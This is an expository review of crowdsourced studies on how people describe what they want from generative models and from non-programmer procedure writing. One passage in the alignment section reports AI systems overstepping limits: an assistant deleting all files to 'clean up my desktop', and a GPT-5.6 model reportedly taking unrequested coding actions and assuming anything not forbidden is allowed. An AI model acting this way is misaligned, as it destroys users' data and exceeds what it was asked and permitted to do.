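# How people describe what they want from generative systems: crowdsourced studies of specification in ordinary language

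## What people want, what they say, and what a system needs

A generative model is a computer program trained on very large numbers of examples to produce new text, images or code. People operate it mostly by typing a prompt, which describes what they want in ordinary language. To find out how well such requests work, researchers run elicitation studies, in which they give participants a target or goal, such as an image, a puzzle or a calculation, and collect the words they use to ask for it. In many of these studies, a second person or a model then acts on those words, and the researchers check the result.

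Participants often come from crowdsourcing platforms, websites where researchers post short paid tasks for registered members. Pickering, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, recruited through a platform called Prolific. They paid each participant $8 and admitted only adults in the United States who spoke English fluently and had finished at least 20 earlier studies with an approval rating of 95% or more. These people have had more practice than most at following written instructions, which matters when a study finds that they could not make themselves understood.

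### One circle, several descriptions

In *Spellburst*, Angert, Suzara and colleagues (2023) also recruited participants on Prolific for a drawing task. In one item, the participant sees a plain circle next to a second image of rough, overlapping rings. They have to tell an imaginary artist how to turn the first image into something in the style of the second. The artist cannot see the second image and gets only one message.

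One participant told the artist to "draw an irregular circle multiple times". Another wanted overlapping pencil lines that form an organic-looking shape. A third wrote steps like those in a photo-editing manual: lower the image's levels by 30%, copy the circle onto a new layer, lower the levels another 5%, distort the copy, and repeat until there are dozens of shapes.

The image of the rings is the target. The participant's intention is any drawing they would accept as right, whether or not they could have said so in advance. This includes more than the target, because the instructions ask for something in the same style rather than a copy, so the participant would presumably accept a few more or fewer rings. The description is the text the participant types, and the output is the drawing the system returns.

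A description becomes a specification when somebody uses it to test whether a drawing is acceptable. "Draw an irregular circle multiple times" is too loose a test, because five wobbly circles in a row, none touching its neighbour, would pass, and hardly anyone who had seen the rings would accept them. Perfect rings drawn in pencil would fail the photo-editing answer, which is too strict because it requires lowering levels by 30%.

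That third participant described operations, while the others described a result. This difference is the main reason a prompt works as a specification. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interactive AI Alignment* that in older software the user picks an operation (delete this word, draw a line here) and the program performs it. With a generative model, the user describes the outcome and leaves the operations to the system. So the prompt has to specify what counts as a finished job, except for what the system can infer from context.

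Describing outcomes to a computer is not new. Terry and colleagues mention SQL, a decades-old language for querying databases, in which the user also states the result and not the steps. But SQL has formal rules that fix what a query means, and English does not. Their running example is the request "Write me a TODO app" (an app for to-do lists), which doesn't specify a programming language, target device or features. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to settle the output, even though every word is clear.

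### Acceptable outputs and possible outputs

Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let A be the set of outputs the person would accept. Let R be the set of outputs that a given receiver might produce from the description in its context, where the receiver is the person or model that has to act on the words. The description is sufficient for that receiver when everything in R is also in A:

R ⊆ A

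R is a set because the same words can lead to more than one result. Two illustrators would draw different rings, and an image model often returns different pictures for the same prompt. R does not have to be small. Someone who asks for a birthday card and does not mind which design they get has a very large A, so very few words are enough.

Consider the list 4, 7, 10, 3, 12. The answer to "Report the even numbers" is 4, 10, 12, and the answer to "Report how many even numbers there are" is 3. Suppose the sender wants the count and writes the second sentence, so that A = {3}. If the receiver takes the sentence as the sender meant it, R = {3} and the description is sufficient. If the receiver skims it and lists the even numbers, R = {"4, 10, 12"}, which is outside A. Pickering and colleagues found that many of the participants who failed this task did this. If the receiver might do either, R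 contains both answers and the description is not sufficient, even when the receiver happens to give the right one.

The word "even" also caused trouble. One receiver in the same study asked the sender whether the answer for the sequence 1223 should be one, because the digit 2 appears an even number of times, or two, because each 2 is an even number. The sender had probably not noticed that the word could be read both ways.

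The sender usually also wants a procedure that works on any list, not a single answer. In that case, A contains only the procedures that give an acceptable answer every time. Whether repeated numbers count once or each time they appear makes no difference for 4, 7, 10, 3, 12, but for 2, 2, 4 it changes the answer from two to three. A description that doesn't say how to count repeats can therefore look sufficient on the first list and fail on the second.

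Requiring R ⊆ A is probably too strict for much everyday use. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, observe that an ordinary user's prompt is typically a one-off, which succeeds if it leads to one satisfactory response at some point in the conversation. Such a user needs only some overlap between R and A, plus the ability to recognise a good output. Developers who build a product on a prompt need more, because the prompt has to work for requests they will never see. So does anyone whose system deletes files or sends messages, because the first attempt may be the only one. The percentages that elicitation studies report measure how often the outputs in the trials fell in A, which is a weaker condition than sufficiency.

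The notation also treats A as fixed, but people's wishes change. The artists Angert and colleagues interviewed described "accident-driven development", in which a mistake on the screen becomes the next idea, so A changes as outputs appear. Elicitation studies mostly avoid this problem by showing a target. This gives researchers something to check against, but it leaves out cases where people find out what they want by looking.

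### The same words for different receivers

Because R belongs to a receiver, a description can only be sufficient for a particular receiver. Pickering and colleagues show this most clearly. In their study, senders described small calculations to human receivers, who then answered 52% of a set of test cases correctly. The researchers later gave the same descriptions to six language models from 2023. When the models answered the test cases directly, their scores ranged from 18.7% for a small Llama chat model to 59.8% for GPT-4.

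Part of that spread must come from models that interpreted the words correctly but made a mistake in the calculation. R doesn't separate these errors from misinterpretations, because it covers everything the receiver might produce, whatever the cause. An output outside A shows that something went wrong between the words and the result, but we need to examine the description more closely to tell whether the words were at fault.

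Instructions that people understand can also be hard for machines to interpret. *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021) examined instructions that had worked between one person and another, and found that the machine techniques of the time had difficulty interpreting them. That result may not hold for later systems, but evidence that a description works for one receiver is still only indirect evidence that it will work for another.

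A prompt that worked can also start to fail when the model is updated, even if nobody edits the prompt. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three jobs, such as that a travel adviser should mention visas and bad weather. They then wrote prompts that stated some of the requirements and left out others. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so leaving one out is often harmless. But an update can change this. When the prompt did not ask for text that a reader could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was on average 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

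Writing everything down, the obvious remedy, can improve the specification and still make the results worse. When Yang and colleagues put more requirements into a single prompt, the models' accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%. Prompts therefore differ from purely logical tests, in which an added requirement can only shrink the set of outputs that pass and does harm only if it rules out something acceptable.

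For an AI system, the receiver includes more than the model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two medical advice systems built on the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The second makes the model collect the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems have different sets R, even for the same question. This thought experiment explains why the definition of R includes the words "in its context".

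### Following the words and serving the intention

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems produce the outcomes people intend, without undesirable side effects. Terry and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things one might try to align a system with, which includes instructions and intentions as separate entries. Some instructions can be satisfied by results the person would reject, so a system can follow an instruction without fulfilling the intention behind it.

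In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The desktop is now clean, so the output arguably satisfies the wording of the request, but it is outside A for practically everyone. OpenAI lists the case under misaligned goals, as a misunderstanding of the task, which requires no malice or hidden aim.

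*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, calls for interpreting requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one can be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its argument rewritten. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect standards that users might not mention even if asked for their goals, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. If they are right, part of A will stay unstated however carefully the user writes, and the receiver has to supply it.

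Developers expect their systems to supply what people leave out. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. Controlling those effects is the difficult part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card*, the safety report for a model released in 2026, describes a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to take or attempt actions the user had not asked for in coding work, although the absolute rates remained low. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the card also warned that the model could assume it may do anything the user has not explicitly prohibited. In set terms, such a model treats everything the description doesn't forbid as part of A. This is a bad assumption about almost any description, because people rarely think to forbid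 everything they don't want.

Terry and colleagues call the process of getting the user and the system to agree on what the system should do "specification alignment". In the first of its three steps, the user specifies the outcome or the system infers a specification. The user then confirms that the system's interpretation matches their own, and they refine that interpretation until the match is good enough. In the to-do example, a coding assistant might reply that it will write a JavaScript and HTML app for adding and deleting items. This reply shows the user part of R, even though the original request has not improved, so a user who wanted a phone app with reminders can now object.

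Confirmation can happen before the system acts, while it acts or afterwards. Acting first is often efficient, for instance when a draft is quick to produce and easy to correct. Terry and colleagues want confirmation to come first when actions are costly, affect safety or cannot be undone. Deleting the files on a desktop meets at least the last condition. The system can also tell the user what it cannot do.

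Specification alignment concerns only how the system interprets a request. An image model that leaves out half of what the user asked for has a specification alignment problem, even if its pictures are photorealistic. If the picture contains everything but looks dreadful, the problem is in the execution. Terry and colleagues also distinguish process alignment (how the system goes about the task) and evaluation alignment (whether the user can check and understand the result). Researchers still use the scheme. Vishwarupe and colleagues, for example, count a model that cannot disambiguate a request as failing at specification alignment.

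People reach much of this agreement by asking each other questions. In *Beyond Prompts* (2024), four users each worked on a task, such as choosing a gift, once with GPT-4 and once with a human assistant who could also use GPT-4. The human assistants asked about the user's situation and checked whether their suggestions were good, which led the users to supply missing information. GPT-4 mostly just answered. Four pairs of people are far too few to establish how common this is, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

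Most research on these interactions has studied requests that return a result within seconds. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) notes that even with these requests, users often struggle to state clearly what they want, and that precision matters more as people hand over longer stretches of independent work. A user who gets the wrong image sees it at once and can reword the prompt. If a system misreads a coding request and works unattended for a day, the user may not discover the mistake until much of the code depends on it.

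## How researchers obtain descriptions without supplying the words

To find out where a request went wrong, a researcher has to know what the person wanted. Researchers usually choose the target themselves and show it to the participant, but participants can then copy the wording of the instructions instead of using their own. If the instructions say "Tell the computer to delete the cube", most people will write "delete the cube".

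Williams and Ortega (2022), in *The Impacts of Referent Display on Gesture and Speech Elicitation*, estimated the size of this effect by comparing two studies from the same laboratory. In each, 24 people wore an augmented-reality headset that displayed a virtual cube and said the command they thought would change the cube in a certain way. One group read the name of the change and heard it read aloud, while the other saw a short animation of it. People in the text group repeated the name 69% of the time. On average, 75% of the text group gave the most popular phrase for a change, compared with 33% of the animation group.

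The copying is most obvious with technical terms. Three-quarters of the text group said "yaw left", a phrase from aviation that few people would choose for turning a cube, while the most common phrase in the animation group was "spin left". Text also inflated agreement on ordinary wording. "Move left" was the most common phrase in both groups, but 88% of the text group used it, compared with 38% of the animation group.

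People were not randomly assigned to the groups, and the animation group had a slightly different task, guessing the command that somebody in another room had given. But the two groups mostly proposed similar hand gestures for the same changes, so it is hard to attribute the difference in wording to differences between the people in them.

People also pick up words in ordinary exchanges. Brennan's *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (1996) describes experiments in which students asked a simulated database questions. If a student asked what college Aida attends, the system might reply that "the school Aida attends is Williams". In the typed version, students switched to the system's word 37% of the time, even though the system had answered their question. When the system asked whether "college" meant "school" before answering, they switched 94% of the time. Participants in an elicitation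 study may well adopt words from their instructions in the same way.

### Ways to convey a target

Researchers can avoid naming a change by showing it in pictures. Angert and colleagues used 20 before-and-after pairs like the circle and the rings. Their instructions still mentioned "a digital tool" and "image 1", and participants repeated some of this wording. One told the artist to "use the tool", and another wanted lines added "to image 1". This repetition does little harm because it concerns the task and not the rings. A bigger limitation is that two pictures don't show which differences matter. One participant asked for the black to become more grey, but the images don't show whether the greyness was essential or just how that drawing came out.

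Silent clips suit targets that move or behave. John Pane and colleagues, who studied how non-programmers word the rules of the video game Pac-Man, used them with very terse captions. Clips supply few words, so participants have to guess what they mean. In the animation that Williams and Ortega examined, the cube gradually brightened to show that it had been selected, and the most common command was "glow". The researchers had already tried other animations, including a pointing arrow and a bouncing cube, and had kept the one that people interpreted correctly most often. A caption reading "selected" would have made the meaning clear, but people would then have said "select", as 88% of the text group did.

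To get a description of a procedure, researchers can show participants inputs and the outputs they should lead to. Participants in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* saw pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned one into the other. These examples don't supply words for the rule, but participants have to work out the rule before they can describe it. To make this easier, the researchers showed each participant the earlier descriptions that had passed a check, but this gave participants the wording that the examples had left out. Brennan's students had a simpler task of the same kind. The attributes in their spreadsheet were unlabelled, so they had to figure out what the values had in common and name it themselves.

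Pickering and colleagues took the opposite approach in their first study and supplied far more words than the task needed. To convey "find the largest number in a list", they told a story about somebody comparing apartments by how many days late they could pay the rent. The story included irrelevant details, the city and the reason for paying late. The interface blocked copying and pasting, and senders had to rewrite the task in simpler, more general terms, for example by changing "sort a list of milk brands" to "sort a list of words". This tests whether people can find the calculation in the story as well as explain it. Details of the story can also reach the receiver. One task, to find two numbers with a given sum, involved choosing scrap wood for a door, and a receiver asked whether they had enough wood glue.

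Their second study used pictures of everyday tasks, such as working out a bill with special offers. The pictures included the Phryges, the mascots of the 2024 Paris Olympics, as distractors. Senders could no longer paraphrase a text, but many forgot to say what they wanted. The goal was unclear in 23 of 100 sampled descriptions, compared with 2 of 100 in the story study. Pickering and colleagues suspect that the picture format was responsible. If so, some of the clarity in the first study came from the researchers' wording, because a story has to state its question and the sender can reuse that sentence. But the picture tasks were also more complicated, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

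Researchers can also show participants no target. Jonas Oppenlaender and colleagues, for instance, asked crowdworkers to write prompts for artworks without giving them a picture to match. This comes closest to ordinary use, but leaves researchers nothing to compare the result with.

The best way to present the target depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A study of word choice should use as few words as possible, even if some participants misread the target. A study of missing information can include more wording that participants might borrow, because researchers can still identify an omitted exception when the rest of the description is copied. They should nevertheless check whether participants got some parts right only because they could copy them.

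### Readers, attempts and proof of understanding

Participants also need to know who will read their text. Angert and colleagues were designing a tool that runs on a language model, but they asked people to write to an artist. Pickering and colleagues caution that people might organise information differently when writing to a model instead of a person, so in their second study they paired senders with GPT-4. Descriptions written for a person can show which details people mention and which they forget, but are weaker evidence of how people write prompts.

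Limiting people to a single attempt shows what they include without help, but it can also make them unusually thorough. Angert's participants knew they had "one shot" and should be as descriptive as possible, which is more encouragement than most people get before typing a prompt. Allowing several attempts is more realistic, but the receiver starts to supply words. In Pickering and colleagues' study, GPT-4 sometimes copyedited a sender's entire description, which no human receiver did. Text revised after that is partly GPT-4's, so a researcher interested in people's own wording needs the first version. The study limited GPT-4 to one round of feedback per task because it could otherwise have kept the sender from finishing by repeatedly calling the description unclear.

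Some descriptions fail because the sender misunderstood the target, not because of the wording. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, participants had to solve the puzzle after describing it, and the researchers discarded the descriptions of those who failed. Pickering and colleagues excluded no one, but had senders answer the same test cases as their receivers. The senders got only 66% right, even though they could still see the original story.

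Discarding senders who misunderstood the task makes the remaining errors easier to interpret, but the sample then leans towards people who are good at puzzles. Keeping them preserves a more ordinary range of people but mixes misreading with poor description. This matters a lot for research on requests to AI systems, because real users may not know exactly what they want, but they have no story about someone else's rent to misread. Researchers who keep everybody should at least report separately on the senders who understood the task.

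### Scoring a description

Pickering and colleagues scored descriptions with four test cases per task. Two were ordinary and two were edge cases, meaning unusual inputs for which the general rule is unclear or has an exception. For the largest number in a list, [1, 2, 3] is an ordinary case and [0, 0, 0] is an edge case. Test cases are quick to mark and leave little room for disagreement, but four of them can't cover a whole procedure, and receivers can guess. One task asks for T if a string of letters reads the same backwards and F if it doesn't, so a random guess would be right half the time. Given descriptions that contained none of the necessary information, GPT-4 still answered an average of 1.85 of the four cases correctly.

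A reconstruction test is harder to pass by luck because a second person reads the description and must draw the whole output, such as a coloured grid, without seeing the original examples. A wrong drawing may still be the reader's mistake, so each description needs more than one reader.

When the output is an image, a computer can calculate how closely it resembles the target. The online game ArtWhisperer does this for players who try to reproduce a picture by prompting an image model. Automatic scoring makes it easier to follow many attempts, but a closer match scores higher even when it may not be better. With the circle and the rings, a good drawing with half as many rings might score worse than a clumsy near-copy. The score also depends on how well the image model draws, not only on the sender's description.

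Raters can instead read the descriptions themselves. Angert and colleagues sorted theirs into semantic descriptions, which say what the result should resemble ("make it look like an iceberg melting"), syntactic ones, which name a property to change (such as the thickness of a line), and mixtures of the two. These categories show how people describe things, but not whether anyone could act on the descriptions. Raters can also check whether the necessary information is there, as they did for Pickering and colleagues. This is slow and depends on the raters' judgement, but it is the most direct way to tell an incomplete description from a receiver's mistake. For calculations, it seems best to run test cases and then have raters check a sample of the descriptions.

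### Why one description per target is not enough

Before graphical menus became common, people often had to type the name of a command, and designers had to predict which name they would try. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20.

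Brennan puts the probability that two people choose the same word for a command at 0.07 to 0.18. To get rid of a file, people might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill", "omit", "destroy", "lose", "change" or "trash". Even accepting 20 synonyms for a single command gave only about an 80% chance of a match. When two people did choose the same word in an application with 25 commands, they meant the same command only 15% of the time.

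These figures are for names of about one word, and whole descriptions can differ in many more ways. A single description per target would therefore reveal more about its writer than about how people describe the target. Angert and colleagues collected 12 descriptions for each of their 20 pairs, from 52 people screened for art experience. Collecting more soon becomes expensive. *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* calculated that 20 responses for each of its 400 puzzles would have cost at least $10,800. The study spent $3,667 instead by using an algorithm to decide which descriptions and puzzles needed more work.

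Once there are several descriptions, researchers can measure how similar they are. The standard measure comes from end-user elicitation studies, in which designers show people the effect of a command and ask what gesture, symbol or word should trigger it. Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues introduced the method in 2005, and Williams and Ortega put the number of such studies at more than 216 by 2020. In *Formalizing Agreement Analysis for Elicitation Studies* (2015), Vatavu and Wobbrock define the agreement rate as the share of all possible pairs of participants who gave equivalent answers. If N people answer and their answers fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the rate is:

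AR = [n₁(n₁ − 1)/2 + n₂(n₂ − 1)/2 + …] ÷ [N(N − 1)/2]

Suppose 12 people describe the rings. Six mention overlapping pencil lines, four mention ripples, and two mention distorted layers. The group of six contains 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, the group of four contains 6, and the group of two contains 1, so 22 pairs agree. Twelve people form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so the agreement rate is 22/66, or 0.33.

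Wobbrock's 2005 formula added up the squares of the groups' shares, which gives 0.39 in this example. This is higher than the new formula's result because the old formula counts each answer as agreeing with itself. If all 12 people gave different answers, the old formula would return 0.08 and the new one zero.

A dozen people is a small group for measuring agreement. If one of the two people who mentioned layers had mentioned pencil lines instead, 27 pairs would agree and the rate would rise to 0.41.

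Vatavu and Wobbrock call rates between 0.3 and 0.5 "high", although two-thirds of the pairs in the example disagree. They based their labels partly on published averages, which were low (all those they list are below 0.45), and partly on a calculation that treats every way of dividing people into groups as equally likely. *Fallacies of Agreement* (2018) argues that such labels rest on problematic assumptions and that the raw rate ignores agreement by chance. It also shows that when two rates do not differ, the usual tests for comparing them report a difference more than 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Vatavu and Wobbrock replied to the criticism about chance in *Clarifying Agreement Calculations and Analysis for End-User Elicitation Studies* (2022).

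The amount of agreement expected by chance depends on the categories. It was only about 0.06 in the gesture data that Williams and Ortega compared, where people could respond in many different ways. But if raters sort descriptions into two types, and people choose between the types at random, about half of all pairs will agree. The agreement rate also depends on what counts as the same answer. Williams and Ortega treated "move backward" and "move backwards" as identical but "move back" as different, and a looser rule would have produced more agreement. An agreement rate for descriptions therefore means little unless the researcher also publishes the categories.

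Agreement also does not mean that the descriptions are good, since the rate would be 1 even if all 12 people left out the same detail.

### Other people's targets and one's own wishes

The main objection to all these studies is that describing a supplied target is different from wanting something. Someone who wants a birthday card knows who it's for and will notice if it's wrong, but a crowdworker describing a picture of a card lacks that knowledge and is paid whether or not anyone would like the card. Pickering and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They wrote their tasks specifically to study communication, and say that people's own tasks are unlikely to come in that form.

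Researchers supply targets because they can score fidelity, meaning how closely the output matches what the sender was trying to convey, only when the target is known. This doesn't show that the results apply to people's own wishes. The results could be too optimistic, because a picture on the screen is complete and doesn't change, whereas an idea in someone's head may be vague. They could also be too pessimistic, because people understand their own bills and schedules better than the ones in a researcher's story. Findings about habits of description, such as forgetting to state the goal, probably carry over best. Exact success rates carry over less well because they depend on the tasks the researchers chose.

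Free prompts and usage logs (records of what people typed into a system) cover some of what supplied targets miss. They show which tasks people bring, how much effort they put into a request when they care about the result, and what they type after seeing a first attempt. Researchers can count how often people mention a length, a format or an audience, but they can't score fidelity, because a log contains the request without the intention behind it. A user who stops after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up, and one who rewrites the prompt may be correcting a misunderstanding or may have thought of something better after seeing the output.

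Asking users to rate the output helps, although a rating given afterwards also reflects any preferences they formed by seeing it. It makes sense to collect evidence from both controlled and open-ended tasks, as Angert and colleagues did when they tested their finished tool.

### Answers written by AI

Crowdworkers can now ask a chatbot to write their description. Pickering and colleagues discarded 8 pairs of participants from their first study (about 6% of the pairs who completed it) and 5 people from their second (about 5%) because they appeared to have used ChatGPT. One description began "Certainly! Here's a simplified algorithm procedure", and another listed all the multiples of 11 and 13 up to 1,000 without being asked. Neither the block on copying and pasting nor the switch to pictures prevented this.

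Two researchers identified these cases by reading the answers, so the counts include only cases they could recognize from the text. The true share was probably higher, because anyone who deleted the "Certainly!" and shortened the rest could have gone undetected. The paper was published in April 2025, so its figures can't establish how common the practice is at the end of 2026.

Even a small share of participants consulting chatbots can distort the results. People who consult the same chatbot are likely to get similar wording, which would raise the agreement rate much as printed commands did for the cube. If the receiver is also a language model, it may follow another model's text more easily than what the participant would have written, and the study would then overestimate how well people describe what they want.

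## Rules, exceptions and sets: how non-programmers word a procedure

The first researchers to collect descriptions of this kind worked in the 1970s and early 1980s. They wanted to know whether people could one day program computers in plain English, so they asked people who had never programmed to describe procedures.

L. A. Miller of IBM began by giving participants English commands to arrange into programs that sorted names (*Programming by non-programmers*, 1974). They did worse when a name could meet either of two conditions than when it had to meet both, and they had trouble with negated conditions. Because Miller supplied the commands, the experiment could show which ideas people found hard to combine, but not how they would have worded them.

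### Miller's file clerks

Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, asked fourteen college students who knew nothing about computers to imagine that they were personnel clerks with three files of records on pay, personal details and jobs. The students received six requests from management and, in their own words, typed instructions that somebody else, such as a new clerk, could follow.

One request was for the employees who were over 50 and earned more than $8 an hour. A student told the clerk to go to the personal file, list everyone over 50, take the list to the salary file, list those who made more than $8 an hour, and put the final list in alphabetical order.

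Like this student, most of the others dealt with whole groups of records. In the four problems that involved searching, between 85% and 96% of the tests they wrote applied to many records at once ("all employees over 50"). A typical program of the time would have checked the records one at a time.

The students also left out what to do when a condition failed. Nobody wrote the equivalent of "otherwise" ("else" in programming languages). Miller showed about two dozen other people a fragment that told the clerk to see if a person was older than 50 and then, as a separate step, to write the name on a list. He asked what they would do if the person was younger. Almost everyone said they would go on to the next person, because that is what one always does. The omission was harmless between people who shared this habit, and the students may have relied on that. Galotti and Ganong tested this possibility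 in 1985 by changing who the instructions were supposedly for.

Other omissions were more serious. Across all 14 students, Miller counted one missing action in each of the two easiest problems and 54 in the hardest, which had two alternative sets of conditions and drew on all three files. The students most often forgot the steps for getting from one file to another, so the difficulty with "or" seen in the 1974 results probably doesn't explain most of the omissions. In the wage problem, some never told the clerk to look up the hourly pay, or to multiply it by the hours worked.

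Miller could not tell whether the students knew the whole procedure and failed to write it down, or had never worked it out. They started typing almost at once, edited very little and remarked that such simple problems hardly needed explaining. Some people who describe a procedure probably haven't fully worked it out. In a study by Pickering and colleagues decades later, senders got a third of the test cases wrong for tasks they had just described.

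Miller also thought that people put the parts of a procedure in a different order from programmers. In his invented example about packing Christmas decorations, the program puts the packing step inside a series of tests for whether each ball is red, large and unbroken. The natural-language version starts with the packing (large red decorations, twelve to a box), then gives the number of boxes and when to stop, and excludes broken ones only in the last line. Miller called the natural-language style "action qualification".

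That order is a problem for a system that acts on each sentence as it arrives. Biermann and Ballard (1980), in *Toward Natural Language Computation*, described such a system, the Natural Language Computer. It displayed tables of numbers, which users changed by typing commands like "add row one to row four". The system carried out each command within a few seconds, and the user could undo it by typing "backup". A packing machine built this way would have boxed the broken balls before it reached the instruction about them, although the user would have seen it happen.

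Biermann, Ballard and Sigmon (1983) tested the system with 23 people, who solved problems like those in a first programming course. *Interactive Natural Language Problem Solving* (Biermann, Rodman and colleagues) reports that it processed 81% of their sentences correctly. In another test, with a simulated voice-operated office system, users quickly learned to speak in slow, simple sentences that a machine could recognise. In these tests, people adapted to the system in front of them. Biermann and colleagues caution that such results depend heavily on how much training people get, so the 81% is weak evidence of how people would word a procedure if left alone. The display also made the task easier than Miller's, because users could work out the procedure one visible step at a time.

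### How much of the wording was Miller's

Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers (2001) suspected in *Studying the Language and Structure in Non-Programmers' Solutions to Programming Problems* that Miller's use of full English sentences to state the problems, and his restrictions on what participants could type, had shaped their answers.

His materials support the suspicion. The request for well-paid employees over 50 began "Make a list of those employees who", and the student's answer contains "Make a list of all employees" twice. The request had therefore already described the employees as a group. Miller also required at least five steps per answer, each on a line of no more than 80 characters and each containing a more or less independent action, so commands in sequence were to be expected.

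The shared requests may also explain why the students' vocabularies overlapped so much, since they all had the same sentences and the same three labelled files in front of them. On average, each of a student's 25 most frequent words was also in the top 25 of 5.7 of the other 13 students. Miller took this as one of the few encouraging signs for programming in English, but Furnas and colleagues found far less agreement when people chose names spontaneously.

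The omissions are better evidence. Miller's instructions stressed detail, especially about the basis for decisions, and the students left steps out anyway.

### Twelve children describe Pac-Man

In Pane and colleagues' first study, which used silent clips, twelve children aged ten and eleven who had never programmed described nine scenes from Pac-Man, a game in which the player steers a character through a maze to eat dots while monsters chase him. The scenes covered such things as what happens at a wall, how the score changes and what a power pill does (it lets Pac-Man eat the monsters for a short time). Five raters coded the answers.

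The raters classed 54% of the statements as event rules, in which one event triggers another, such as the next level starting when Pac-Man has eaten all the dots. Another 18% were constraints, such as Pac-Man being unable to go through walls. Only 12% were commands to carry out in sequence, the form that was required by Miller's numbered lines and that most programming languages used.

When an operation affected several objects, the children expressed it as an operation on a set 95% of the time and as a loop (do this to one object, then the next) 5% of the time. Miller got almost the same result with a different age group, tasks and instructions, but his participants could have copied the group wording from his sentences. The children had no such sentences to copy, so their study is a useful check on his.

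Participants also left repetition implicit in 73% of cases, as when somebody says that Pac-Man goes left until he reaches a wall. The sentence specifies when the movement ends, and the reader has to infer that he keeps taking small steps until then.

The children expressed complicated conditions in several ways. In 27% of cases they stated a general case and then its exceptions, for example that a monster kills Pac-Man, but if he has had a power pill, he can eat the monster. Like Miller's instruction to pack the decorations, the general rule is wrong without the text that follows it.

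Non-programmers described arithmetic incompletely 59% of the time. In a typical case, they wrote that Pac-Man gets more points for eating something but not how many. Miller's students had similarly left out parts of the wage calculation, although they had the numbers in their files.

Twelve children writing about one game can't show how people in general describe procedures. A game also consists largely of objects acting on one another, so people are likely to describe it with event rules. In a second study, Pane and colleagues therefore included adults as well as children and replaced the game with database and numerical tasks. Participants saw tables of data and described how the computer should turn one into the other. One table, for example, listed people's average scores, and the computer had to add an assessment of each person's performance.

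People still preferred to operate on whole groups and to describe arithmetic in ordinary words instead of formulas. When they added an entry to a list, they tended not to make room for it first, though a program that stores the list in numbered slots would have to. The evidence for event rules still comes mainly from the game, since a table of scores doesn't change by itself. The use of sets is the best-supported finding about form, because it appears in tasks involving a personnel office, a maze and a table.

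Pane and Myers then built a programming language whose features follow from these studies and bring it closer to the way people already write. *Using HCI Techniques to Design a More Usable Programming System* presents the result, HANDS, an event-based system for children.

### When "and" means "next"

Some of the trouble comes from words that mean different things in English and in programming languages. In a program, "and" joins two conditions that must both be true, but in the children's descriptions it sometimes meant "next". In many programming languages, "if X then Y" means that Y happens only if X is true. The children more often used "then" to mean "afterwards".

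Suppose a child writes, "If Pac-Man eats a power pill and touches a monster, he eats the monster." Anyone who has watched the game understands that Pac-Man eats the pill first and can then eat monsters for a while.

Suppose a program tests the sentence literally, 60 times a second. Pac-Man eats the pill at check 100 and runs into a monster three seconds later, at check 280. The condition is false both times, because he isn't touching a monster at check 100 and is no longer eating a pill at check 280. Unless he touches a monster at the same moment he eats a pill, the condition is never true and the monsters keep killing him.

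A programmer would fix this by making the program remember that Pac-Man has eaten a pill. The rule then works at check 280, but it also still applies at check 28,000, almost eight minutes later, when the effect should have worn off. The first mistake came from reading "and" too literally, and a better reader would avoid it. No reading of "and" can prevent the second, because the child never wrote how long the effect lasts.

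A program can also misinterpret "then" the opposite way, as "afterwards" when the writer means "if so". If a clerk's instructions say "see if the person is over 50, then write the name on a list", the program checks each person's age but lists everyone in the company regardless of the result.

### What is left when a language model reads it

Miller concluded that there were three obstacles to programming in English: people's writing style, the dependence of meaning on context, and the knowledge of the world that writers take for granted. He expected the necessary technology to be a number of years away.

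Language models have removed most of these obstacles. Given "all employees over 50", a current model writes the loop, skips anyone aged 50 or under and stops at the end of the file. It can also turn event rules into working code, and it normally infers that the pill comes before the monster. As recently as 2024, *NoviCode* presented it as a challenge to produce programs with loops and conditions from the everyday language of people who don't know the technical terms.

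Set wording can still be ambiguous, because a phrase for a group may not settle what belongs to it. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicate occurrences from a list while keeping the order. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program deletes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 5. Another keeps the first of each and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) discusses a request with the same two readings and observes that subtle ambiguities can lead models to write the wrong code even when the request includes examples that resolve them.

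A missing restriction is harder to recover than an ambiguous one. Another task that Yang, Hu and colleagues describe originally asked for the product of a number's odd digits, which for 3526 is 15. They deliberately made the instruction vaguer by asking for the product of the number's digits, which is 180. Probably no reader, human or machine, would guess from the new version that the even digits don't count.

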